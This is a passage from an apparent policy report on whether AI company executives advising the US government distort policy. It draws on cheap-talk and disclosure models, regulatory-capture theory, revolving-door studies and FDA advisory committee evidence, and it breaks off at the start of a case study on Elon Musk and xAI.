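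Suppose the unknown fact is the right length for a mandatory safety test, as a fraction of a year. Before getting advice, officials consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Their loss is the square of their error, so large errors are much worse than small ones. The adviser runs a company that would benefit from slightly longer tests, perhaps because its rivals would find them harder to afford. Everyone knows that the adviser always wants a test 0.1 years (about five weeks) longer than the right length.

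The adviser cannot credibly report the right number. If officials believed the report, the adviser would add 0.1 to it. If they subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the adviser would add 0.2, and so on until officials could learn nothing from a precise number. But the adviser can credibly say whether the right length is "short" or "long" if the boundary between the two is in the right place.

A boundary at 0.5 would fail. Officials would choose the midpoint of whichever half the adviser reported, 0.25 for "short" and 0.75 for "long". If the truth were 0.45, the adviser would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, and would say "long" even though the truth was in the lower half.

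The boundary has to be where the adviser is indifferent between the two answers. Call it *a*. Officials choose *a*/2 after hearing "short" and (1 + *a*)/2 after hearing "long". At the boundary the adviser wants *a* + 0.1, and this must be equally far from both choices:

(*a* + 0.1) − *a*/2 = (1 + *a*)/2 − (*a* + 0.1)

The solution is *a* = 0.3. Officials then choose 0.15 or 0.65, and an adviser who wants 0.4 is 0.25 away from each. The same method shows that a third category is impossible with this bias, because its lowest boundary would have to be below zero. So although the adviser knows the exact answer, they can credibly reveal only whether it is below or above 0.3.

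Even this crude advice cuts officials' average squared error by more than half. Without it, they choose 0.5 and that average is 1/12, or about 0.083. The advice lowers it to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. More biased advisers reveal less, and one with a bias of 0.25 or more reveals nothing.

The officials in this model know the adviser's bias and allow for it, so their decisions are right on average. The adviser's stake still harms them by leaving them with less information. If real officials take advice at face value, the stake could also distort their policy.

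Suspicion can also do more harm than the bias. If officials let this adviser decide alone, every test would be 0.1 too long, for a squared error of only 0.01. This supports those who defend interested advisers, but only when the bias is small and officials know its size. With a bias of 0.3, letting the adviser decide would be worse than having no advice at all. Suspicion also hurts the adviser, whose average loss in the original example is about 0.041 and would fall to 0.01 if officials could trust an honest report. An adviser who mostly wants good policy therefore has a selfish reason to divest, because officials would then believe more of the advice.

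### Adding a second adviser

Krishna and Morgan extended the model to two advisers who both know the truth and speak in turn, with both present. The results depend on whether the advisers are biased in opposite directions.

Suppose a second company wants tests shorter than the right length. Its executive speaks first, and the executive who wants longer tests speaks second. Officials adopt the rule of accepting the first executive's number unless the second executive's is at least 0.2 higher, in which case they accept the higher number.

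Suppose the truth is 0.5 and the second executive would like 0.6. If the first executive reports the truth, the lowest number the second could get by objecting is 0.7, which is no closer to 0.6 than 0.5 is, so the second agrees. If the first understates the truth as 0.4, the second can object and get exactly 0.6. The first executive, who wanted a shorter test, then gets a longer one than honesty would have produced.

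This threat keeps the first executive honest whenever the truth is below 0.8. Above that, a large enough objection would have to exceed 1, and officials would never choose such a number, so they learn only that the truth is between 0.8 and 1. Their average squared error falls from 0.031 to about 0.0007. This improvement comes from each adviser's reason to fear the other's reply, and it holds however large the first executive's bias is.

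A second adviser who is biased in the same direction provides no such threat. The first can exaggerate a little, confident that the second will go along. Krishna and Morgan give an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. Consulting only the less biased adviser leaves an average squared error of 0.0083, and consulting only the more biased one leaves 0.0332. If officials consult both, and the advisers know about each other, the lowest error they can achieve is 0.0247. Officials would do better to hear only the less biased adviser, who becomes less informative when the other is added. If neither adviser knew about the other, combining their reports would reduce the error slightly, to 0.0081.

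Opposed advisers can also be too extreme to help. When both have biases of at least 0.5, officials learn nothing from either, which Krishna and Morgan call the "crossfire effect". If only one is that extreme, the more moderate adviser has to speak last for the advice to help. *A model of expertise* (2001), the version published later, adds that opposed advisers may reveal everything if the debate allows a rebuttal. One short statement from each executive may therefore tell officials much less than a debate with rebuttals would.

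### How far the assumptions fit AI companies

The two-adviser results depend on strong assumptions: both advisers know the truth perfectly, everyone knows both advisers' biases, the answer is a point on a single scale, and officials can't commit in advance to punishing disagreement. Krishna and Morgan say their model is only a partial account of how to choose advisers, because real experts know different things. A second chipmaker might want the same export policy as Nvidia and still tell officials something about demand that Nvidia didn't know.

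In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the decision maker must pick one of two experts' proposals. A second expert can help in this model even if equally or more biased than the first, and the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. This model may describe a busy minister choosing between two draft rules better than Krishna and Morgan's does. So the claim that a like-minded second adviser adds nothing strictly holds only when the advisers know the same facts and give advice in the way Krishna and Morgan assume.

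Officials often don't know their advisers' biases. A developer may want strict tests because it expects to pass them, or loose ones because it is behind schedule. *Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019) studies a decision maker who cannot tell which advisers share the public's aims and which would say the same thing whatever the truth. As this uncertainty grows, the benefit of having specialists shrinks. When the uncertainty is large enough, the decision maker does best by holding a vote that requires a qualified majority and gives no extra weight to expertise.

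People may not reason as the models require, even when the advisers' biases are clear. In a laboratory experiment by Vespa and Wilson (2016), participants who received advice from several senders often used rules of thumb that varied with the senders' biases. Officials have more practice than laboratory participants but less time for each decision.

### When advisers can prove what they say

Cheap talk is the pessimistic case, because governments can check some of what companies tell them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the other main family of models, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Test results fit this description fairly well if the company has to hand over the records.

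An official may then need only one adviser. Suppose that a developer has scored its model for safety from 1 to 10, and the official knows that the score exists. A developer with a 10 will publish it. Silence then implies a score of 9 at most, so a developer with a 9 will publish too. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. A sceptical official can therefore assume that a developer who stays silent scored a 1.

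Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competing advice informs a decision maker. If the decision maker understands the subject, knows the informant's interests and reasons carefully, competition among informants may be unnecessary. Otherwise, competition isn't generally enough, but it can make up for the decision maker's ignorance when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because some party will then want to reveal whatever another prefers to hide. Courts rely on something similar when they hear opposing lawyers.

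This matters for AI because officials often don't know which tests a company has run, and they can't infer anything from its silence about a test they don't know exists. A rival could tell them about the test only if it knew of it, and AI companies guard their unreleased models closely. Google's researchers may know that a certain kind of test tends to reveal problems without knowing what OpenAI found when it ran one. Rivals are therefore better at correcting general claims about the technology, such as how long a test takes, than claims about one company's model.

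In Gentzkow and Kamenica's (2011) model, greater competition tends to bring out more information when parties choose what to investigate before they report and each can investigate anything the others can. AI companies do not meet the second condition because they cannot investigate one another's private models. If disclosing evidence takes money or effort, each company may also leave it to someone else, and *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that a decision maker can then be worse off with more informants.

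The number of people who receive the advice may also matter. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl model cheap talk from advisers who each hold a different piece of the information, much as each AI company knows its own model best. In their model, such advice is completely uninformative when it has a single recipient but can reveal everything when it has several. They apply this result to the openness of advisory committees, and it gives some theoretical support to the public meetings that FACA normally requires, but not to private dinners with a president.

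### Questions with more than one part

AI policy usually involves more than one decision, such as how long to test models and how many chips to let companies sell abroad. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that having several issues to decide can make it easier to learn from biased advisers, even when their conflict of interest is very large.

Suppose a chipmaker wants more exports than officials do but agrees with them about testing, while a developer wants shorter tests but agrees with them about exports. Officials can ask the chipmaker about testing and the developer about exports. Neither company has a reason to mislead them on the question it is asked, so officials learn both answers. If each company disagrees with officials on both issues, officials can still look for a combination of the two issues on which that company has no reason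 to mislead them, as long as the two companies' biases don't point in the same or exactly opposite directions.

An earlier draft, *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999), takes an example from the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act. Environmental groups gave Congress information about health and largely ignored jobs, while opponents of tighter rules talked mostly about unemployment in the car industry. Congress learned a good deal from the two together. The example fits the theory only loosely, because each side talked about what it cared about most, whereas under the theory Congress would question each side where its bias was weakest.

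Battaglini's method would be even harder to apply to AI companies. It requires both advisers to know about both questions, and a chipmaker may know little about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. It also assumes no limit on how extreme the truth can be. Even if a council covers many subjects, the method fails when two developers want shorter tests and fewer export limits in the same proportions, because then neither is more trustworthy than the other on any question.

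### How companies can gain at the public's expense

In all these models, officials want good policy and lack only information. Another line of research starts with what companies want from regulation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and usually get rules that benefit them, for example by keeping out new competitors. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board was created in 1938. Each existing airline gained a great deal from this, while each passenger lost too little to organise against it. Although the airlines were rivals, they had no reason to correct one another about the need for the board.

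Companies also find allies with better motives. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described the coalition behind laws that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable argument for the laws. Bootleggers supported the bans because they could sell illegal liquor while the shops were shut.

AI policy has such coalitions on more than one side. People who fear catastrophe from AI may support a testing rule alongside a developer that expects it to burden rivals. Those who fear that China will overtake the United States may oppose the rule alongside a developer that wants to avoid the cost. The moral argument that wins can change with the government, according to *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review that draws on its author's experience in several US administrations. One executive may even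 have both motives, sincerely believing in a rule that is also profitable. The theory doesn't show that the moral argument is wrong, but it suggests checking the details of a rule, because a sincere advocate and a company seeking protection may both favour the rule but disagree about whom it should exempt.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a rule can help one company against another. A large company could cut prices to drive out competitors, but it would lose money in the meantime and might never recover it. Raising competitors' costs is safer because it works even if they stay in business. Higher costs make them produce less, so the large company can raise its price or sell more. A mandatory product standard, for example, may cost the large company almost nothing if its products already comply. The strategy is profitable when the price the large company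 can charge rises by more than its own average cost does.

Their analysis deals mainly with costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory has the same focus. But much of the cost of testing a model is fixed, meaning it is about the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on testing. A large developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and $2 billion in profit. A small one has $80 million in revenue and $16 million in profit, the same 20 percent margin. If the small developer closes, half of its customers move to the large one. They bring in $40 million a year in revenue and cost $16 million a year to serve.

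| | Large developer's annual profit | Small developer's annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | $2,000 million | $16 million |
| **Rule covers both, and both stay open** | $1,980 million | Loss of $4 million |
| **Rule covers both, and the small developer closes** | $2,004 million | Closed |
| **Rule exempts small developers** | $1,980 million | $16 million |

The large developer gains $4 million a year from a rule that costs it $20 million. If small companies were exempt, it would lose the full $20 million, so it has a reason to support the rule and oppose the exemption. The rule might still benefit the public, because tests that prevent a serious accident could easily be worth more than the competition lost. But an official who heard only from the large developer might never learn that a cheaper version of the rule existed.

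Rivals can also benefit from the same rule. Salop and Scheffman show that a rule that raises every company's costs equally can increase the industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter and customers will pay higher prices. None of the companies on an advisory council would then have a financial reason to object.

### Predictions for the cases

Rivalry should help most on questions where the companies' interests oppose each other and officials hear from both sides. Chip exports are a good candidate because Nvidia and the American developers have largely opposite stakes in them. Open-weight rules are another, as is model testing, which divided AI companies during 2026. In these cases there should be signs that officials dropped or corrected a claim after a rival challenged it. If both sides had access and a one-sided claim still became policy, that would count against the prediction.

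Every company in the earlier table gains something from federal override of state laws. A council of ten executives should therefore be hardly more informative than one executive on this issue, and the arguments they leave out would have to come from states, consumer groups or independent researchers. If a company did oppose a policy that would profit the whole industry, it would more likely be acting from conviction than from rivalry.

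The risk that a government will favour one company is probably greatest when that company's executive advises alone, whether in a formal post or in private conversation, and competitors learn about the favour only after the decision. Competitors who know about a proposal in time can object even without a seat on any council, so access to the decision matters more to them than a formal title.

Companies trying to raise their rivals' costs would likely support rules they already meet and fight hardest over thresholds and exemptions. A developer that backs a testing rule that would cover its own models but exempt smaller competitors gives up the advantage in the table, which makes its stated concern for safety more believable.

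## What studies of revolving doors and advisory committees have found

No one has measured how much AI executives change the policies they advise on. The best evidence comes from agencies that make thousands of similar decisions, such as granting patents or reviewing drugs, where researchers can compare people who have a private stake with people who don't. Some ties are associated with large differences in how people vote and others with no difference that researchers could detect, so the results don't support a general rule that a stake changes decisions. Among one group of government lawyers, those who later left for private firms had, if anything, been tougher than those who stayed.

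### How much a connection is worth

Former government staff may do well as lobbyists because they understand policy or because they know the people who make it. To separate these explanations, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, tracked how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. These lobbyists still understood policy as well as before, but they had lost their contact in the Senate.

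One study found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue when the senator left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had held powerful committee seats. No earlier trend, such as a loss of business as the lobbyists' party lost ground, explains the fall, according to a passage from the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). Revenue also dropped sharply for lobbyists connected to a small group of senators who left unexpectedly.

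These figures measure what clients paid for a connection, which may differ from what it got them, since a client could pay a well-connected lobbyist for years without changing any law. The result also suggests that a connection can suddenly lose its value, which matters to AI companies that hire from one administration and then have to deal with the next.

### Officials who later join industry

The US patent office has unusually good data on officials and their next jobs. The office sends each application to a specialised team and then, more or less at random, to an examiner on that team. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications, where the pay is much higher. The office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm, so each side knows who it is dealing with.

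Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied just over a million patent decisions, most of them from 2001 to 2015. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower figures come from comparing how each examiner treated the future employer and other firms, so general leniency alone can't explain them.

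Tabakovic and Wollmann also tested whether examiners had approved a firm's applications because they admired its work, and then gone to work there for the same reason. Examiners were about 5 percentage points more lenient towards other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, even though those firms never hired them. Leniency was greater in years when private employers were hiring. Examiners who later left the patent office were also lenient towards firms near their old universities, an area where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.

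The leniency seems to have let weaker applications through. Other patents cited those granted to an examiner's future employer 21 to 27 percent less often. These findings do not show that anyone made a deal, since an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann also do not recommend banning such moves. A ban could discourage talented people from joining the office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

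A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, suggests the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31 percent of them had left for private law firms. If the lawyers had gone easy on companies to please future employers, their cases should have had milder outcomes.

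On average, SEC lawyers who later left the agency did not go easier on defendants. In cases with damages, they won larger sums than lawyers who stayed. The difference was clearest for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with joining a firm that did a typical amount of this work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent increase in the likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who win hard cases show defence firms how useful they would be on the other side.

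Some results fit the more cynical account. Enforcement outcomes were weaker on some measures for lawyers who worked in Washington, close to senior officials, and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study's largest gap is that deHaan and colleagues could not see investigations that the SEC dropped before filing charges. A lawyer who wanted to do a future employer a favour might well do it by dropping a case at that stage. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, examined how the study measured its two central concepts, the incentives that outside jobs create and the strictness of oversight.

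Both findings can be true, partly because the studies addressed different questions. Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether examiners favoured the firm that later hired them. In the SEC study, researchers mainly asked whether lawyers who left had been tougher overall than those who stayed. An official could be tough overall and still slightly easier on one firm.

The employers also want different things. A patent firm wants the patent office to grant its applications, and it learns about an examiner from each decision. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC wants someone who can win those cases, and it probably gets more clients when the SEC is feared. Supervision differs too. A large fraud case is public, while Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's approval of a junior examiner's decision as mostly a rubber stamp. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door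 Depend on Context* (2025) surveys the research and reaches a similar view, that whether the revolving door is desirable depends on the agency.

AI officials could fit either pattern. Like the SEC lawyers, a government tester who finds a dangerous ability in a frontier model demonstrates a skill that every developer needs. An official who decides which company gets a contract or an export licence is closer to a patent examiner, and there are so few large AI companies that the official's future employer might be easy to guess.

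Many of the people in the AI cases moved in the opposite direction, from industry into government. The evidence on such moves is thin but mildly reassuring. In a smaller set of 195 observations, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in outcomes between lawyers who had come from private firms and other lawyers. But those lawyers had left their old firms, whereas an executive who joins a government council usually keeps the company job and the shares.

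### What a White House visit is worth

Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, studied executives' access to government through meetings rather than government appointments. They searched White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 for senior executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, and found 2,401 meetings with federal officials. In a typical year, about 11 percent of the companies had an executive who visited, but these companies made up about 40 percent of the index's value.

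They then compared each company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movement. From one day before a meeting to ten days after it, the shares did 0.38 percent better than expected. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $380 million. The gain was 0.51 percent for companies that had given more to President Barack Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27 percent for the others.

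An earlier version of the paper, described in the Washington Examiner's *Study documents how profitable access to Obama’s White House was*, found no significant gain around cancelled visits. This suggests that the meetings themselves mattered, rather than executives simply tending to visit when business was going well. In another test, companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.70 percent worse than otherwise similar companies in the three days after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. The comparison adjusted for lobbying, campaign donations and government contracts, but companies close to Obama may also have stood to lose from Trump's policies in ways it missed.

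Brown and Huang found two likely sources of the share-price gains. After the meetings, the companies received more government contracts than comparable companies did, and regulators seemed to treat them more favourably. The evidence on regulation is weaker because it relies on the tone of news about regulatory actions. The higher share prices suggest that investors valued access even without a formal role, but they aren't evidence of distortion, because investors would also reward a company whose executive had pointed out a mistake in a rule.

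Repeating this study for AI would be hard because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares in 2025, and the first Trump administration stopped publishing visitor logs in 2017.

### Votes on drug committees

The drug advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are the closest equivalent to a council of rival advisers that researchers have studied. When a company (the sponsor) applies to sell a drug, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether the drug is safe and effective. Many of these experts have worked for the sponsor, its competitors or both.

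The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees' votes, but it declined to approve 67 percent of drugs after a negative vote, according to research by Joseph Daval reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. From 2010 to 2021, the agency approved a drug over a committee's objections about once a year.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Earlier studies had found no statistically significant link between members' financial ties and their votes. Pham-Kanter had far more data and could separate members with ties only to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors.

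The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that members with a tie were as likely to vote for the sponsor as members without one, and a higher number means they were more likely to. The table converts the ratios into percentages, assuming that members without ties split evenly. The ranges are rough 95 percent intervals calculated from the published ratios and p-values.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor | Rough range |
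|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 50% | – |
| **Sponsor only** | 1.49 | 60% | 51–68% |
| **Sponsor and its competitors** | 1.16 | 54% | 43–64% |
| **Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only** | 4.97 | 83% | 62–94% |

According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), committee members with financial ties only to a drug's sponsor were more likely to support the drug, and those who sat on the sponsor's advisory boards were much more likely to. Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks only for it also voted more favourably. Overall, members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from members with no ties, but those who received speaking or similar fees from both were less likely to support the drug than those with no ties.

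The estimates do not clearly show that rivalry cancels bias. The range for members with ties on both sides includes no bias at all, but also a bias as large as the one estimated for members with ties only to the sponsor. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

Even if the difference is real, rivalry may not explain it. The argument for rivalry is that approving a drug helps the sponsor and may hurt its competitors, so someone paid by both has less to gain from either vote. But a scientist whom several companies want to hire may also be more eminent and less dependent on any one of them. Companies may also choose advisers who already like their drugs, in which case the opinion led to the financial tie.

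The FDA had also screened these committee members. Under federal law, members who could gain financially from a decision about a drug cannot vote on it unless the agency grants a waiver, so the largest stakes were probably missing from the data. An AI founder with most of their wealth in one company has a stake well outside the range Pham-Kanter could study.

The encouraging result is about individuals who each had ties to several rivals, whereas most members of a council of AI executives have an overwhelming tie to one company. When a decision concerns their own company, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg are each more like the members in Pham-Kanter's study who had ties only to the sponsor. Having both on one council may lead them to check each other, but the FDA data do not test that. An academic who consults for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be more like the members with several ties.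 So might some venture capitalists, though an investor in several AI developers still gains from a rule that helps all of them.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), by Peter Lurie of the watchdog group Public Citizen and colleagues, examined 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. According to a summary in Pink Sheet, a trade publication, it found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and votes, and excluding the members with those conflicts would not have changed the outcomes. Members with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the drug, the opposite of what narrow self-interest predicts. One explanation is that people who work with drug companies tend to sympathise with the industry. Rival AI executives could share a similar sympathy for their own industry, and competition between them would not correct it.

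Later research hasn't settled the question. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. Expertise predicted votes better than money did. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

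Gentilini and colleagues found a much more consistent pattern among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. These speakers resemble lobbyists more than advisers, and companies may have paid some of them to attend because they liked the drug.

### What happened when the FDA changed its rules

Congress tightened the rules in 2007 by capping the number of committee members with conflicts. In 2012 it removed the caps, a change that Medical Xpress (2013) described as a top priority for the drug industry. Researchers at George Washington University warned that panels could fill with people who had ties to drug companies.

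Cooper and Riskind found that excluding members with conflicts under the tighter rules sharply reduced the average expertise of the committees, and that votes for approval went up. If conflicts had mainly been pushing members towards approval, those votes should have gone down. Perhaps the excluded experts had been better at spotting weaknesses in a drug. Other things about the drugs or the agency may have changed around the same time, so this doesn't prove that excluding people with a stake makes advice worse. But it is the best available evidence for those who defend interested advisers on the grounds that people with conflicts often know the most.

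The FDA also started using its committees less. Daval found that about half of new drugs went to a committee in 2010, but only 6 percent did in 2021. An agency that finds outside advice inconvenient can stop asking for it, regardless of its ethics rules. In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced that employees of companies the agency regulates would no longer serve as official committee members where the law allowed their removal. Most of those employees had been non-voting industry representatives. In 2026, the White House appointed the heads of Nvidia and Meta to PCAST.

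The FDA's rules still miss indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 percent the group took money from the sponsor. The FDA can allow participation in such cases through a special waiver, but it has never published one. Filling seats on an AI council with academics and nonprofit staff would raise the same issue, because AI companies and their investors fund many universities and policy groups.

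Meeting in public can also make advisers less candid. Sean Tunis, who has worked at both the FDA and Medicare, recalled in AJMC's report that experts on a Medicare committee would express doubts in private but almost none would repeat them at a microphone. Officials learned more from them by asking for ratings of the evidence instead of a decision. Open meetings let outsiders watch for bias, but they may discourage an executive from criticising a rival that is also a customer.

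### Research on AI policy itself

In an early study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences US policy and what a captured policy would look like. The experts mostly worried about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals and too little on others.

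Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials regard as a problem. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. Seven mentioned the status that officials attach to technology companies, and seven mentioned the media.

These counts reflect what experts had noticed or worried about. They don't measure how often each kind of influence occurs or how much it matters, and the 17 experts came from one policy community, so they may have picked up the same ideas from each other. Still, the most common answer describes influence that is hard to detect. If executives persuade officials that the main danger is losing to China, no one proposes a strong testing rule, so nobody needs to weaken it later.

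More recent work draws on documents. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators, and *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the themes of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Comments and hearings are good research material because they leave a full public record, but an executive who can speak directly to the president needs these channels least.

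Lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence, since a company may spend more because it is losing. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, Amazon $4.4 million, Google $2.9 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million. Anthropic's spending was up from $360,000 a year earlier, but the company was also fighting the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its technology, and Trump officials were calling it "woke".

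The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to examine Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House. Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and hired Benjamin Buchanan from there to work on AI policy. The newspaper reported that both men had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and that the staff Matheny brought in later promoted policies Anthropic supported.

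The records show who hired whom, and it is fair to question the funding, but it is less clear whether the funding influenced policy. CSET opened in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded, and its researchers were already writing about the security risks of AI. The investor may have funded both the research and the company because of the same concern. If so, the policies could have been identical without any stake in Anthropic.

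### Former officials at AI companies

The Revolving Door Project has published the largest public lists of people who move between government and AI. The lists are useful data, but the group has a strong view and campaigns against corporate influence. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 98 former senior officials at AI companies by August 3, 2026. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, the group's Dardari (2026) argued that such hires help the industry get what it wants from government, such as looser regulation and lucrative contracts.

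The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reported that Anthropic's hires include Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly. Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's models and later became CAISI. Her move appears to resemble the patent examiners' situation, but nobody has compared how the institute treated Anthropic and its competitors.

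AI companies hire Republicans too. Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials during the year, one of them to its board, and that OpenAI had hired at least three. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reported that Anthropic's recruitment of Biden staff had aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI. This fits the research on lobbyists and senators, but it also suggests that a connection to the party out of power may be worse than having no connection.

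The Revolving Door Project's tracker lists 98 people who moved from government to AI companies and makes it easier to check what they did in government, but it can't show whether such moves are unusually common. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so even if all 98 people had held one, they would be under 3 percent of the total. The project found its cases by searching for former officials at AI companies, and it counted cloud providers, consultancies and some venture capital firms as AI companies. It did not publish a comparison with former officials who went to banks or universities, and AI companies were hiring quickly from other sectors too. The project acknowledges that the Trump administration pushed some career officials out, but argues that they could have found work elsewhere.

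Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), which covers the Trump administration, selects people differently from the group's other list. It profiles those whom the group holds responsible for unpopular AI policies. Some, such as David Sacks, moved from industry into government. Others, including Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief lobbyist Chris Lehane, hold no government post and are listed for their influence. Comparing the lengths of the two lists therefore wouldn't show which party has closer ties to the industry. The word "villains" also shows that the group had judged the people on the list before compiling it.

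The Revolving Door Project's entry on Dean Ball shows how much a tracker leaves out. The project credits Ball with drafting most of Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, and by August 2026 listed him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. The sequence looks suspicious, and it is a reason to treat his praise for OpenAI's June 2026 policy proposal more cautiously.

The case that the Action Plan was distorted is weak, though. Ball had already set out similar views in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from April 2025. He opposed a central AI regulator partly because professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, might capture it. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which would not obviously help OpenAI, since it earns most of its money from closed ones. OpenAI may have hired Ball because it liked these views. Such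 a hire would still give other officials a reason to adopt views that AI companies like, and a list of names can't show whether they have.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The findings about types of tie probably apply best to AI. FDA committee members who owned part of the sponsor or sat on one of its advisory boards were more likely to support its drug, while those who also had ties to its competitors showed no detectable bias. There is no obvious reason this pattern would be limited to medicine. Access to government is probably valuable to AI companies too, since they depend on contracts, export licences and regulation at least as much as the average company in Brown and Huang's sample.

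The methods are hard to apply to AI policy because it consists of few decisions about few companies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference that Pham-Kanter found, a rise in favourable votes from 50 to 60 percent, a researcher would need about 390 independent votes from members with a stake and another 390 from members without one. PCAST has thirteen members, and the Revolving Door Project counts twelve of them as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, which would leave only one member for comparison.

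AI advisers also aren't chosen at random, and presidents tend to choose advisers who already agree with them. The patent office, by contrast, assigns applications with little regard for how easy they are to approve, so easy applications can't explain the examiners' leniency.

Departures offer a partial way around this, as they did for the lobbyists whose senator left office. Elon Musk left government in May 2025 and Sacks gave up his White House post in March 2026, so researchers could check whether policy shifted afterwards. But each departure is a single observation, and Sacks kept much of his access because he went straight on to co-chair PCAST. Dated documents are likely to be more informative, especially drafts of a rule from before and after an executive intervened, or opinions an adviser published before acquiring the stake.

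## Elon Musk in government while running xAI

From January to May 2025, Elon Musk worked in the White House while running xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. He had launched the company in 2023 and also led Tesla, SpaceX and several others. In government, he was a senior adviser to Trump and the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a project to cut federal spending, staff and regulation. He was therefore helping to reshape agencies that could buy xAI's models or a competitor's.

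One of those competitors was OpenAI, which Musk co-founded in 2015. He left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. In February 2025, while working at the White House, he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but the board rejected the offer.

### The post and its dates

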